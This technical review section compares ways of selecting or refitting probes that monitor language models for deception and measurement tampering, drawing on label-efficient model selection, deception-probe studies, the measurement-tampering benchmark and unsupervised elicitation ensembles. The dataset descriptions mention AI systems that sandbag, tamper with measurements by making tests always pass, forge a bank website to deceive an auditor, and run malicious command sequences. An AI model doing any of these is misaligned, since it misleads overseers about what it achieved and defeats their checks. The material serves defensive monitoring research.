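Source scores poorly predict which candidate will do best on the target data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five deception probes on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on two other deception datasets. A logistic-regression probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.996 on source data and 0.571 on the target data. A simpler last-token probe, which uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes, scored lower on source data (0.948) but higher on the target data (0.696).

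The developer therefore needs a selection set, a small number of labelled inputs from the target distribution. The number of labels needed depends heavily on which inputs the developer labels.

### Why labels on disputed inputs are worth more

A label can't help choose between two candidates that classify the input the same way, because it changes both their scores equally. In the two-coordinate example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) agree on the lie in role-play but disagree on the lie outside role-play, so only a label for the second lie settles the choice.

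Suppose first that a developer ignores this and labels random target inputs. Lee and colleagues give a bound on how many labels that takes, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its true value. With m random labels, the chance that one candidate's measured error rate is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2·exp(−mΔ²/2). With N candidates, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ gives

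m = (2/Δ²) · ln(2N/δ)

For 100 candidates, a margin Δ of 0.05 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 800 · ln(4,000), or about 6,600 labels. Any two candidates whose error rates differ by more than 0.05 will then be ranked correctly, and the chosen candidate's error rate will be at most 0.05 above the best candidate's.

This calculation assumes that the labels are correct, that the inputs are independent random draws from the target distribution, and that the developer trained the candidates without using these labels. The result is a worst-case figure because the calculation assumes nothing about how the candidates' errors are related. The number of candidates has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm, and choosing between only two would still take about 3,500 labels under the same bound.

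Now suppose that there are two candidates and that the developer labels only inputs on which they disagree. For a yes-or-no verdict, exactly one candidate is right on each of these inputs. If the better candidate is right on a share q of them, and the developer draws n of them at random and picks whichever candidate is right more often, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong choice to

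exp(−2n(q − ½)²)

With q = 0.9, this is exp(−0.32n), which falls below 5% at n = 10. The exact binomial probability is lower, with a 3% chance of a wrong choice after three labels and a 0.2% chance of a tie or a wrong choice after ten.

The figures 6,600 and 10 are answers to different questions, so their ratio overstates the benefit of labelling disputed inputs. The table shows each step separately. In the last three rows, two candidates disagree on 10% of target inputs, and one is right on 90% of those disagreements, so it is 8 percentage points more accurate overall.

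| Candidates | Use of labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100, ranked to within 5 points | Random inputs, with a separate accuracy estimate for each candidate | About 6,600 |
| 2, which differ by 8 points | Random inputs, with a separate accuracy estimate for each candidate | About 1,370 |
| The same 2 | Random inputs, counting only those on which they disagree | About 100 |
| The same 2 | Disputed inputs only | 10 |

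Comparing the two candidates on the same inputs, instead of estimating each one's accuracy separately, reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about 14, even with randomly chosen inputs. Labelling only the inputs on which the candidates disagree reduces it by a further factor of 10, because they disagree on a tenth of random inputs. If they disagreed on 1%, the further reduction would be a factor of 100.

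A developer doesn't know q in advance. If the candidates were equally good, one would win by 9 to 1 or more only about 2% of the time, so a split like that is good evidence that the winner is better. A 6 to 4 split is very weak evidence. When q is 0.6, the bound rises to 150 labels, but a wrong choice then matters little. Candidates that disagree on 10% of inputs, for example, would differ in accuracy by only 2 points.

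Wrong labels also raise the number of labels needed. Disputed inputs are likely to be harder for people to judge than ordinary ones. If labellers are wrong on a fifth of them, a candidate that is right on 90% will match the label on only 74%, and the bound rises from 10 labels to about 26.

### Which disputed inputs to label

With more than two candidates, most inputs separate only some pairs. In the best case, one candidate is always right and the developer can always find an input that splits the remaining candidates evenly. Each label then eliminates half of them, so seven labels are enough to find the right one among 100. But a single wrong label eliminates the right candidate, and in practice no candidate is always right.

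Lee and colleagues use a less strict rule for DivDis. For each target input, they add up the differences between the predictions of every pair of heads. They then label the inputs with the largest totals and keep the head that is most accurate on them. In a test on handwritten digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks, one label was enough to choose the better of two heads, compared with about 32 when the inputs to label were picked at random.

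Other methods choose inputs one at a time. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) keep a probability that each candidate is the best and update it by Bayes' rule after every label. Their method uses agreement and disagreement among the candidates to decide which input to label next. On 26 benchmark tasks, it found the best model with over 70% fewer labels than the best earlier method. In *All models are wrong, some are useful*, Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) tested more than 1,500 trained classifiers and report needing up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method, or up to 72% fewer when a model within one percentage point of the best was good enough. For inputs that arrive in a stream, *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (2020) presents a method and reports that competing methods can need up to 2.5 times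 as many labels to reach the same accuracy.

The figures with "up to" are best cases. All three methods were designed for choosing among general classifiers, but they should in principle work for probes, since a set of probes is also a pool of trained classifiers. With only two or three candidates, labeling a random sample of the inputs they disagree on is simpler and probably works almost as well.

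The sample should be random because the most disputed inputs may not be typical. For example, two heads might differ most on very long prompts, and the head that is better on those could be worse on the rest. If two candidates are compared on a random sample of all their disagreements, the one that is more accurate overall is more likely to win, because the two are equally accurate where they agree.

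For a monitor, missed attacks and false alarms do different amounts of harm, but each lowers plain accuracy equally. A developer can avoid weighing them against each other by setting the candidates' thresholds so that each flags the same number of unlabelled target inputs. Suppose two candidates each flag 200 of 10,000 inputs, and 150 of these are the same. Each then flags 50 that the other passes. If 30 of the first candidate's 50 are attacks and only 10 of the second's are, the first catches 20 more attacks and raises 20 fewer false alarms. The developer can estimate the fraction of attacks in each group of 50 by labelling a few inputs from it. The labels then also go to inputs that at least one candidate has flagged, which is where rare attacks are most likely to be.

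### Why the winner looks better than it is

The winner's score on the selection set tends to overstate its accuracy on new inputs. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80% and the developer tests them on 100 random labelled inputs. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 · 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. If the candidates' errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the winner will appear to be about 90% accurate even though its accuracy on new inputs will still be 80%.

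The bias is smaller when the candidates make similar mistakes, because an easy or hard sample then moves all their scores together. If the correlation between errors is r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.9, the winner would appear about 3 points too accurate instead of 10. Candidates trained with the same recipe but different seeds often have correlated errors, so choosing among them carries less bias, but also less potential gain, than choosing among candidates trained to differ.

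Scores on disputed inputs are even less suitable for reporting, because they rank the candidates without measuring how accurate any of them is overall. A candidate that is right on nine of ten disputed inputs may be 99% accurate on ordinary inputs, where the candidates agree, or 60% accurate if they all share a mistake.

The developer can measure the chosen probe's accuracy on a separate test set of random target inputs, used only after choosing. Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 labels. A team with 400 labels might therefore use 20 on disputed inputs to choose a probe and 380 to test it. If the team then changes the probe because of the result and retests it on the same 380, the test set has become another selection set.

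When labels are too scarce for this, the developer can use cross-validation, setting aside a fifth of the labels, choosing a candidate with the rest, scoring it on the part set aside, and repeating until each fifth has been used for scoring. The average score has much less bias, but it describes the selection procedure rather than any one probe, since each round may choose a different candidate.

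Neither remedy helps if the labelled inputs come from the wrong distribution. Kramár and colleagues chose their Gemini seeds using only short prompts, and the attention probe they chose had about twice the test loss of the best one.

### Choosing one probe for many kinds of deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines how to select among deception probes on the language model Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learns from contrast prompts, which place an instruction to be honest or dishonest before the same statement of fact. The probe has to detect which instruction the model received from the activations on that statement. The last five tokens are left out so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the statement is true.

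To find out which design choices matter, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of selecting tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the figure given earlier, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. A team that wants candidates with real differences should therefore vary the instructions first. (These percentages depend on how widely each factor varied. The Gemma probes came from only three layers, for instance.)

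They then compared three ways of choosing the instructions, using ten deception datasets:

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions from earlier work | 0.689 | |
| One probe for all ten datasets, chosen on validation data | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| The best probe for each dataset, chosen with that dataset's own labels | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The candidates in the last row each target a type of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. Natarajan and colleagues call this row an oracle because the candidate with the highest score on each dataset is picked after testing. The row therefore includes the selection bias described above.

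They also measured how much of the choice was luck. They split each dataset in half, chose the best of 16 probes on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, and was in the top three in 67%. So most of the oracle's advantage is probably real, but not all of it. Many of the probes also give very similar scores (six of them have correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another), so missing the best one often makes little difference.

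The small gain from a single probe may partly reflect how the validation labels were used. The 150 labels covered 25 honest and 25 deceptive examples from each of three datasets. An AUROC near 0.7 measured on 25 examples of each class has a standard error of about 0.07, so a set this small cannot reliably separate probes that differ by a few hundredths. On one of the three datasets, the standard probe already scored 0.984 and the best specialised probe 0.985, so those 50 labels could rule out bad candidates but could hardly identify one that beat the standard probe.

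Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which types of deception worry them and use probes made for those types. To test whether this works without an oracle, they generated artificial datasets for the 16 types. The probe made for a type beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 but ranked among the top three on only eight. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps in choosing a probe, but a few labelled examples of that type would still be useful.

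The largest single gain came on a dataset in which the model is under pressure to deny facts it knows. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, and the best specialised probe had 0.697. Reversing the standard probe's verdicts would have raised its AUROC to 0.626, capturing over three quarters of the gain. The developer would have needed only a very small number of labels, enough to establish that the probe ranked examples the wrong way round.

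### Choosing directions instead of whole probes

Instead of choosing among finished probes, a developer can use target labels to choose which directions in the activations a probe may use. Yoo and Skapars did this for their probes trained on role-played deception. Their method starts with no components and adds them one at a time:

1. It takes the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations vary most.
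2. It adds each unused component in turn to the set chosen so far, fits a probe on the role-play data using only that set, and measures the probe's AUROC on labelled target examples.
3. It keeps the component that raises the target AUROC most, and stops when no component raises it by more than 0.001.

The search stopped at an average of 8 to 15 components, depending on the target dataset. The table gives the results for the two harder datasets. One is the sandbagging dataset, and in the other, a model acting as a trader decides whether to admit to using inside information.

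| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play probe on full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play probe on components chosen by a language model, with no target labels | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play probe on components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe fitted to target labels, on all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On a third dataset, the original probe already reached 0.874 and there was little room to improve.

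As Yoo and Skapars note, the label-guided results are an upper bound on what source-trained probes can achieve. They scored each probe on a fifth of the target data that the search had not used, so the scores are not inflated by testing a probe on the data used to select it. But the search compared well over a thousand probes for each target dataset and used many labels. Removing ambiguous answers left 255 labelled examples for insider trading and 621 for sandbagging, and four fifths of these were available in each round. A developer with 20 labels should expect worse results. The study also used only one language model and one source dataset, so nobody knows whether other models or source datasets would yield such a small set of transferable components.

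Simpler rules for choosing components did worse. Choosing the components with the most variance did much worse on both harder datasets. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe did about as well as no selection, which suggests that this probe relies mostly on features of the role-play data. Even with the components weighted most heavily by a probe trained on target data, a probe trained on the role-play data did worse than chance on sandbagging. A component can separate the target classes well and still make the probe less accurate, because it may relate to deception differently in the role-play data that sets its weight.

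GPT-5-mini, the language model in the second row of the table, chose components without any target labels. For each component, it received the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast between them and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. One of these contrasts denying or deflecting a question with giving specific details. Compared with the label-guided search, this selection closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% of the gap on sandbagging.

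The sandbagging result is too weak to rely on, but the approach takes almost no effort and may help narrow a large pool before anyone labels an input. Lee and colleagues used a similar idea for images, displaying which part of a picture each head relied on. A single training picture was enough to see that one head used the digit and the other the vehicle. A developer could likewise read the passages that each candidate probe scores highest. If one candidate's highest scores are all on dialogue in quotation marks, for example, it is probably a role-play detector.

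### Choosing a probe or refitting one

In the last row of that table, Yoo and Skapars got a slightly better result by fitting a new probe to the target labels than by using the same labels to choose components for the old one. A developer with target labels can always refit, which may make the search for diverse candidates unnecessary.

The best-known version of refitting comes from image classification. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network normally, then replace its final layer with one fitted on a small dataset in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. The final layer is a linear classifier on the network's last activations, so refitting it amounts to training a linear probe on new data.

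It works because a network that relies on a spurious feature often still encodes the intended one. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on bird photographs in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy was 38.4% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, accuracy on the harder bird type rose to 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave the background too much weight.

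They also found that refitting failed when handwritten digits predicted the label perfectly and the intended feature was the much harder difference between cars and trucks. The network did not encode the vehicles well enough for a new layer to tell them apart. This risk is lower for a probe on a language model, because the source labels don't affect the model's activations, but the activations may lack the information for other reasons.

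LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, use disagreement to choose which examples to label for refitting. They save a copy of the network early in training, compare its predictions with the finished network's on held-out data, and request labels only where the two disagree. On one dataset this required only 20 labels. They then continue training the final layer on the labeled examples. These labels are more useful than random ones because the spurious feature is misleading in an unusually high share of the disagreements.

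The table gives accuracy on the worst group for four datasets: birds on backgrounds, hair colour of celebrities, toxic comments, and sentence pairs.

| Method | Birds | Hair colour | Toxic comments | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with balanced classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New final layer, with labels for class and spurious feature | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |
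| Final layer trained further on disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The gains are large on three datasets, but on sentence pairs they are within the variation between runs. The 20 labels don't include a small validation set, labelled for the spurious feature, that LaBonte and colleagues used to tune the method. They report that the method still works with 1% of those validation labels.

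This technique could work for probes that depend on their initial weights. In the two-coordinate example, a probe that starts at (0.3, −0.1) flags the lie outside role-play early in training and misses it later, so comparing the early and late versions would single out that input for labelling. A probe that starts at (−0.3, 0.1) misses the lie throughout, and the comparison finds nothing, so it would be safer to use several starting points than one.

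Refitting a network's final layer can help even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data, but the reason is unclear. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* proposed an explanation based on how training compresses each class's activations, but its experiments did not support that explanation. A probe developer should not count on this benefit, because the language model's activations do not depend on which source examples the probe has seen. Refitting on more source data of the same kind would therefore only repeat the original training.

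### How many labels refitting takes

Choosing a candidate takes fewer labels than refitting because there is less to learn. Fitting d weights with M labels, as Pro2 does for its final classifier, gives an error that scales roughly as √(d/M). The usual bound for choosing among N candidates scales only as √(ln N/M). Since ln 100 ≈ 4.6, choosing among 100 candidates takes about as many labels as fitting five weights, while a full linear probe on a typical language model has thousands of weights. With a penalty on large weights, refitting needs fewer labels than this comparison suggests, but still more than choosing does.

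In the two-coordinate example, one label is enough for refitting. Adding the lie outside role-play to the training data, weighted as heavily as all the source examples combined, gives the intended probe. But in thousands of dimensions, the probe can fit that label by using anything unusual about the text, such as its topic, and may still miss the next lie.

Experiments on images fit this pattern. On two datasets where the spurious feature perfectly predicted the source labels, Lee and colleagues found that DivDis with 4 target labels beat a final layer refitted with 128. This comparison favours choosing a candidate over refitting, because the refitted layer used activations from a network trained only on the misleading source data. A language model's activations do not have this limitation.

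Pro2 is a middle option between choosing a candidate and refitting, since it fits new weights on only a few directions learned from source data. Chen and colleagues compared it with fitting a final layer on all the directions. On a dataset of animal photographs, Pro2 reached 91.2% with one labelled image per class, and the full layer reached 87.1%. With five per class, the figures were 99.2% and 98.8%. On satellite images, Pro2 was still 2 points ahead at five per class. Both methods also used a target validation set for tuning, so they used more labels than these counts include.

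Studies of deception probes, however, favor fitting a new probe over choosing an existing one, because they had more labels. Yoo and Skapars used about 200 labels for insider trading and 500 for sandbagging, both to guide their search and to refit a probe. The refitted probe did as well as the search on insider trading and somewhat better on sandbagging. Natarajan and colleagues fitted probes to 80% of each of their ten datasets and tested them on the rest. These probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, while the best existing probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. Some of that advantage may come from the new probes learning quirks of each dataset, which a probe trained elsewhere cannot do. Even so, if none of the existing probes is good, no method of choosing among them can match a new probe.

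Refitting a probe is likely to do as well as choosing a candidate once a developer has a few hundred varied target labels, with dozens of positives among them. Fewer labels may be enough if the developer first compresses the activations to a few directions that still contain the concept. Choosing is better with perhaps 5 to 50 labels, provided at least one candidate is good. It is also safer when the labels cover only part of the target distribution, such as attacks by a single red team. A refitted probe could learn that team's writing style, whereas the candidates are already fixed and the labels only determine which one is chosen.

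The same caution applies to refitting on disputed inputs alone, because they are not a representative sample of the target data. The developer should mix them with the source examples or train the existing probe a little further, as LaBonte and colleagues do with the final layer.

With saved activations, a team can try both approaches in minutes and compare them on the final test set. If the chosen probe and the refitted one disagree on 5% of 380 test inputs, they disagree on about 19. If one probe is right on 15 of those and the other on 4, the difference is unlikely to be luck. Picking the winner this way reuses the test set, but with only two probes the resulting bias is at most about half a standard error.

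## What have diverse probes achieved on safety tasks?

Most tests of diversify-then-select training used photographs, in which people can easily see what each head has learned. Two studies come closer to monitoring language models. Daniels and colleagues used ACE and DivDis to detect tampered measurements and got good results with small models. A 2026 study combined the scores of up to 256 probes to separate true statements from false ones, and found that combining them helped only in some cases.

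### The measurement tampering benchmark

Developers often can't observe directly whether an AI system achieved the intended result, so they rely on measurements, such as whether a program passes its tests. A system tampers with measurements when it makes them look good without achieving the result, for example by changing the tests so that they always pass. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing tampering detectors.

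Each input has several yes-or-no measurements of whether an outcome happened. An input whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome happened and a fake positive if it did not. The trusted set contains simple cases without tampering, so all the measurements match the true outcome. The untrusted set contains harder cases, including some fake positives. The developer has the measurements for both sets but knows the true outcome only for the trusted set.

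Each input in the Diamond in a Vault dataset is a short Python program that creates a vault with a diamond inside. A "protector" and a "robber" then take actions that may remove the diamond. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". A robber can take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code overwrites the shine check and the description. The table gives the make-up of the 20,000 untrusted training programs.

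| Diamond still in the vault | Measurements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (real positive) | All positive | 40% |
| No (fake positive) | All positive | 10% |
| No | All negative | 35% |
| No | Some positive, some negative | 15% |

The score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. A detector that predicts only whether all measurements are positive scores 0.5, because they are all positive in both groups.

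In the trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "all measurements are positive" always have the same label, so the labels cannot separate the two concepts. In the untrusted set, their labels differ on the fake positives, which gives a mix rate of 0.1.

A second dataset, Generated Stories, contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that has to reach a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and reading the transaction records. In some stories the AI plans to deceive the auditor, for example with a forged website. Probes that Roger and colleagues fitted to the trusted stories had AUROCs clearly below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones.

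The best method on most of the datasets was probing for evidence of tampering. It trains a probe to distinguish the trusted set from programs or stories whose measurements contradict each other, since such contradictions often result from failed tampering. The hope is that the probe will also recognise successful tampering.

That probe detects tampering, which differs slightly from detecting a missing diamond because code can tamper with a measurement while the diamond is still there. Roger and colleagues removed such programs from the Diamond validation set, arguing that either kind of detector would take away an AI's incentive to tamper. The benchmark therefore doesn't penalise a tampering detector for raising an alarm when the diamond is safe.

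### Identifying the right head without target labels

After training two heads, a developer usually needs a few target labels to find out which one learned the intended concept. Measurement tampering is an exception because, when the measurements and the actual outcome disagree, the measurements are almost always positive and the outcome negative. Tampering makes a bad outcome look good, and a good outcome almost always produces positive measurements.

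Daniels and colleagues built this into ACE. They assigned head 1 to the outcome and head 2 to the measurements. They kept only the half of ACE's loss that trains head 1 towards a negative prediction and head 2 towards a positive one.

Suppose both heads have learned the right concepts and assign 99.9% probability to their own predictions. The loss on fake positives is then about 0.002. If the heads were swapped, this version of ACE would search for inputs where the measurements are negative but the outcome is positive. The table contains none, so ACE would select inputs on which the heads agree, and the loss would be about 6.9. Ordinary ACE trains both kinds of disagreement equally, so swapping the heads doesn't change its loss.

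The same reasoning would work in the two-coordinate example if the target data contained lies outside role-play but no honest role-play. Any disputed input would then be a lie, and the right head would be the one that flags it. The reasoning doesn't work when lies outside role-play and honest role-play are both common.

One-sided training can still teach a head the wrong concept. Suppose head 1 learns to answer yes only if all measurements are positive and the program contains no unfamiliar action. This rule fits the trusted set, which contains only easy actions, and disagrees with the measurements in the required direction. But it would also reject many real positives. We can use the direction of error to identify the stricter head, but that head may be strict about something other than tampering. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that moving from easy to hard inputs may make the heads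 disagree where the true concepts agree.

The direction of error is also less certain in Generated Stories. Roger and colleagues included stories in which someone else tries to make the AI look unsuccessful. If they succeed, the outcome is positive but the measurements are negative. The one-sided loss doesn't train on such cases as long as they are rare, but if they were common, the reversed heads could also reach a low loss.

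### ACE and DivDis results

Daniels and colleagues tested both methods on these two datasets with eight seeds. They used the code model CodeGen-350M for the vault programs and Pythia-1B for the stories. They set the bound on the mix rate to 0.1 and chose the learning rate and loss weight without using true outcome labels from the untrusted set.

Probing for evidence of tampering had the highest AUROC on both datasets, at 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, ACE did not match the tampering probe but beat both baselines by a wide margin. One baseline is a probe fitted to the trusted set, and the other predicts whether all measurements are positive. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but trailed ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

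The mix rate explains part of DivDis's disadvantage. In the untrusted vault programs, the outcome is positive 40% of the time and the measurements are all positive 50% of the time. The two concepts would be independent at a mix rate of 0.5, but the actual rate is 0.1, and they share about 0.61 bits of mutual information. DivDis penalises mutual information between heads, so it penalises the correct pair. For the stories, the dataset's published proportions give only about 0.36 bits. This should have hurt DivDis less, yet it fell further behind, so something else must also matter, possibly ACE's use of the known direction of error.

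ACE also had a favourable bound, because about 10% of the untrusted inputs are fake positives. A developer who didn't know this rate would have to guess it or estimate it with the less reliable procedure based on held-out loss. Even a correct bound can be too high for a particular batch. ACE's image experiments used batches of 64. With 64 programs per batch, the method selects six, but about 37% of random batches contain fewer than six fake positives.

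Unlike the tampering probe, ACE needs no contradictory measurements, so Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could help against an AI that never leaves traces of failed tampering. But both of their datasets contain such traces. The benchmark's other two datasets, about text properties and the correctness of functions, lack strong evidence of failed tampering and would have tested this claim better. The function dataset would have been a hard test, since none of Roger and colleagues' techniques came close to a probe trained on the true labels, and even that probe did poorly. It is also the dataset they consider closest to a problem developers will soon face.

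ACE's loss does not use untrusted measurements, but ACE may still benefit from them in this benchmark, because the detectors start from a language model that has already learned to predict the measurements on both sets. To predict them well, the model probably has to represent whether the diamond is there, which would make it easier for the detectors to learn this. A deployed language model wouldn't normally have had this training.

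### Why the 2023 and 2025 scores are not comparable

Daniels and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with the 2023 results. The earlier study's tampering probe had AUROCs of 0.95 on the vault programs and 0.86 on the stories, compared with 0.985 and 0.961 in the later study. Daniels and colleagues suspect that the language models that predict the measurements differ because of their initial weights and data order, but can't rule out a more important difference. For the stories, the earlier study also used a larger model, Pythia-1.4B.

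If they are right about the vault programs, retraining the underlying predictor changed the score by 0.035, over three times the gap between ACE and the tampering probe. An ensemble of detectors built on one predictor would not measure this variation.

The number of test stories also adds uncertainty. Roger and colleagues' validation set has 675 stories, with about 90 fake positives and 110 real positives. At that size, an AUROC of 0.96 has a standard error of about 0.014.

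Commercial interests are another reason to want an independent replication. Two of the 2025 paper's six authors, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the research. The paper describes ACE as "patent pending". Fortune (2023) reported Gorman's statement that a patent was pending, and named Armstrong as the company's cofounder and chief technology officer. These interests don't make the results wrong, and the paper itself reports that an older method did better on both datasets.

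### Combining probes without labels for the task

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a language model's activations still reveal which statements are true when people cannot label any examples of the task, perhaps because it is too difficult for them. In this harder setting, the developer has only unlabelled examples of the task and labels for a much easier one.

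For each claim, Canavan and colleagues wrote one prompt that ends with a positive answer, such as "True", and one that ends with a negative answer, such as "False". They took the activation at the last token of each and subtracted the average for all prompts with that kind of ending. This removes most of the difference caused by the last word itself. If φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the two centred activations, a probe with direction w gives the claim a truth score of

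w · (φ⁺ − φ⁻)

The ensembles add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. Each probe's direction is either random or a principal component of the differences between paired activations. Unlike ACE's heads, the probes are not trained to disagree, and each ensemble produces one combined score, so there are no candidates to choose from later.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds probes to the ensemble one at a time, and each one classifies the training examples. A probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half the examples and −1 otherwise. A weight of −1 reverses the probe's predictions, so that probes with opposite directions don't cancel each other out.

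Easy-to-hard weighting uses the labelled easy task, which is to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger. If probe i has an AUROC of aᵢ on that task, its weight is

exp(aᵢ/0.1) / Σ exp(aⱼ/0.1)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at 0.5. If the other 127 probes are all at 0.5, it gets 30% of the total weight.

### Why a consensus can favour the wrong feature

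In the two-coordinate example, consensus weighting turns random probes into a role-play detector. Suppose all four combinations of lying (±1) and role-play (±3) are equally common in the unlabelled data. The role-play coordinate is three times as large, so about 80% of random probes classify by role-play alone. Consensus weighting reverses some of these probes so that they all agree. Their role-play weights then add up, while their weights on lying have random signs and mostly cancel. Adding more members makes the ensemble a purer role-play detector.

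In the same data, the principal components are the role-play direction (0, 1) and the lying direction (1, 0). If the easy task separates lying from role-play, the lying component has an AUROC of 1 on that task and the role-play component has 0.5. Easy-to-hard weighting then gives the lying component 99.3% of the weight, and the ensemble correctly scores the lie outside role-play at +0.97. If lying and role-play also coincide in the easy data, both components have an AUROC of 1 and get equal weights. The score is then 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−3) = −1, and the ensemble misses the lie.

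A feature is salient if it has a large effect on the activations. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) had already reported that unsupervised methods seem to find the most salient feature, whether or not it relates to what the model knows.

### Results on maths, politics and online comments

Canavan and colleagues tested their ensembles alongside single probes and prompting methods on three datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K contains school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers added an irrelevant feature, such as a remark that a professor favours the answer, to one randomly chosen solution per problem. LIAR contains political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Civil Comments contains news-site comments that may be toxic, sexually explicit or both.

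| Dataset | What the prompt asks for | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Professor's opinion | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Unusual punctuation | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Past or future tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political leaning | All methods except ensembles of principal components followed political leaning more closely |
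| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All methods except one prompting method followed toxicity about as closely or more |

The LIAR result is the best evidence for ensembles. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, every method except ensembles of principal components mainly detected political leaning. Ensembles of random probes may have failed because nearly every random direction includes some of the political feature, while principal components can separate it from the rest. On Civil Comments, however, ensembles of principal components did not help either. Canavan and colleagues conclude in the March 2026 blog version, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that ensembles improve performance "occasionally (but not reliably)".

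Probes with larger outputs have more influence on an ensemble's total score. Rescaling every probe to have the same variance would reduce the influence of role-play in the two-coordinate example, but it made performance worse on GSM8K with the professor's opinion.

Even these results slightly overstate how well the methods that use no labels perform. Such a method can separate true claims from false ones without showing which group is true. Canavan and colleagues chose the direction with the higher AUROC for those methods, which a developer could not do without at least a few labels.

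### Detecting malicious commands

Their test on Ctrl-Z is closer to a monitor's work. Each example is a ten-step sequence of computer commands from an AI agent, and the malicious sequences download and run dummy malware. Ordinary traffic is mostly safe, so the researchers also trained on unlabelled data in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

With such data, no ensemble had an AUROC above 0.75. A single probe trained only on the labelled number comparisons reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.67 with the 8B model. Labels from an unrelated task therefore helped more than a large ensemble, at least with the larger model. The blog version attributes some of the difficulty to irrelevant features such as answer length, which hurt performance even when half the training sequences were safe.

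Another test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct label. A good method should give the opinions scores near the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variance in scores came from the maths solutions. This share is 50% if the scores for maths and opinions have the same distribution, and it approaches 100% if the opinions score close to the average for maths. The share was below 60% for every method that didn't use labels for the task. The test used the ensembles' combined scores, so it didn't measure whether disagreement between their members would have flagged the opinions.

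### Why ACE did better

Neither study tested the other's methods, and the tasks gave the developer different information, so the difference in results does not show that ACE is a better algorithm than the ensembles.

ACE had labels for simpler examples of the same task. Both heads had to predict correctly whether the diamond was present in thousands of easy programs, which ruled out most irrelevant directions. The consensus ensembles had no labels, and the easy-to-hard ensembles had labels only for number comparisons. A probe can classify number comparisons well and still track political leaning on LIAR, because the comparisons have no political content that would reveal the error.

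ACE also used the fact that tampering only makes outcomes look better. The professor's opinion offered no comparable fact to use, because it favoured correct and incorrect solutions equally often. Left-wing statements, likewise, can be true or false.

The spurious feature in the tampering task may well have been highly salient, since the language model had learned to predict the measurements. But salience does less damage when each head produces a separate classifier, because one head can learn the measurements while the disagreement loss pushes the other towards a different rule. When an ensemble adds its members' scores instead, a salient feature can dominate the total. The small effect of tense and the large effect of the professor's opinion show that a feature's salience depends on the dataset.

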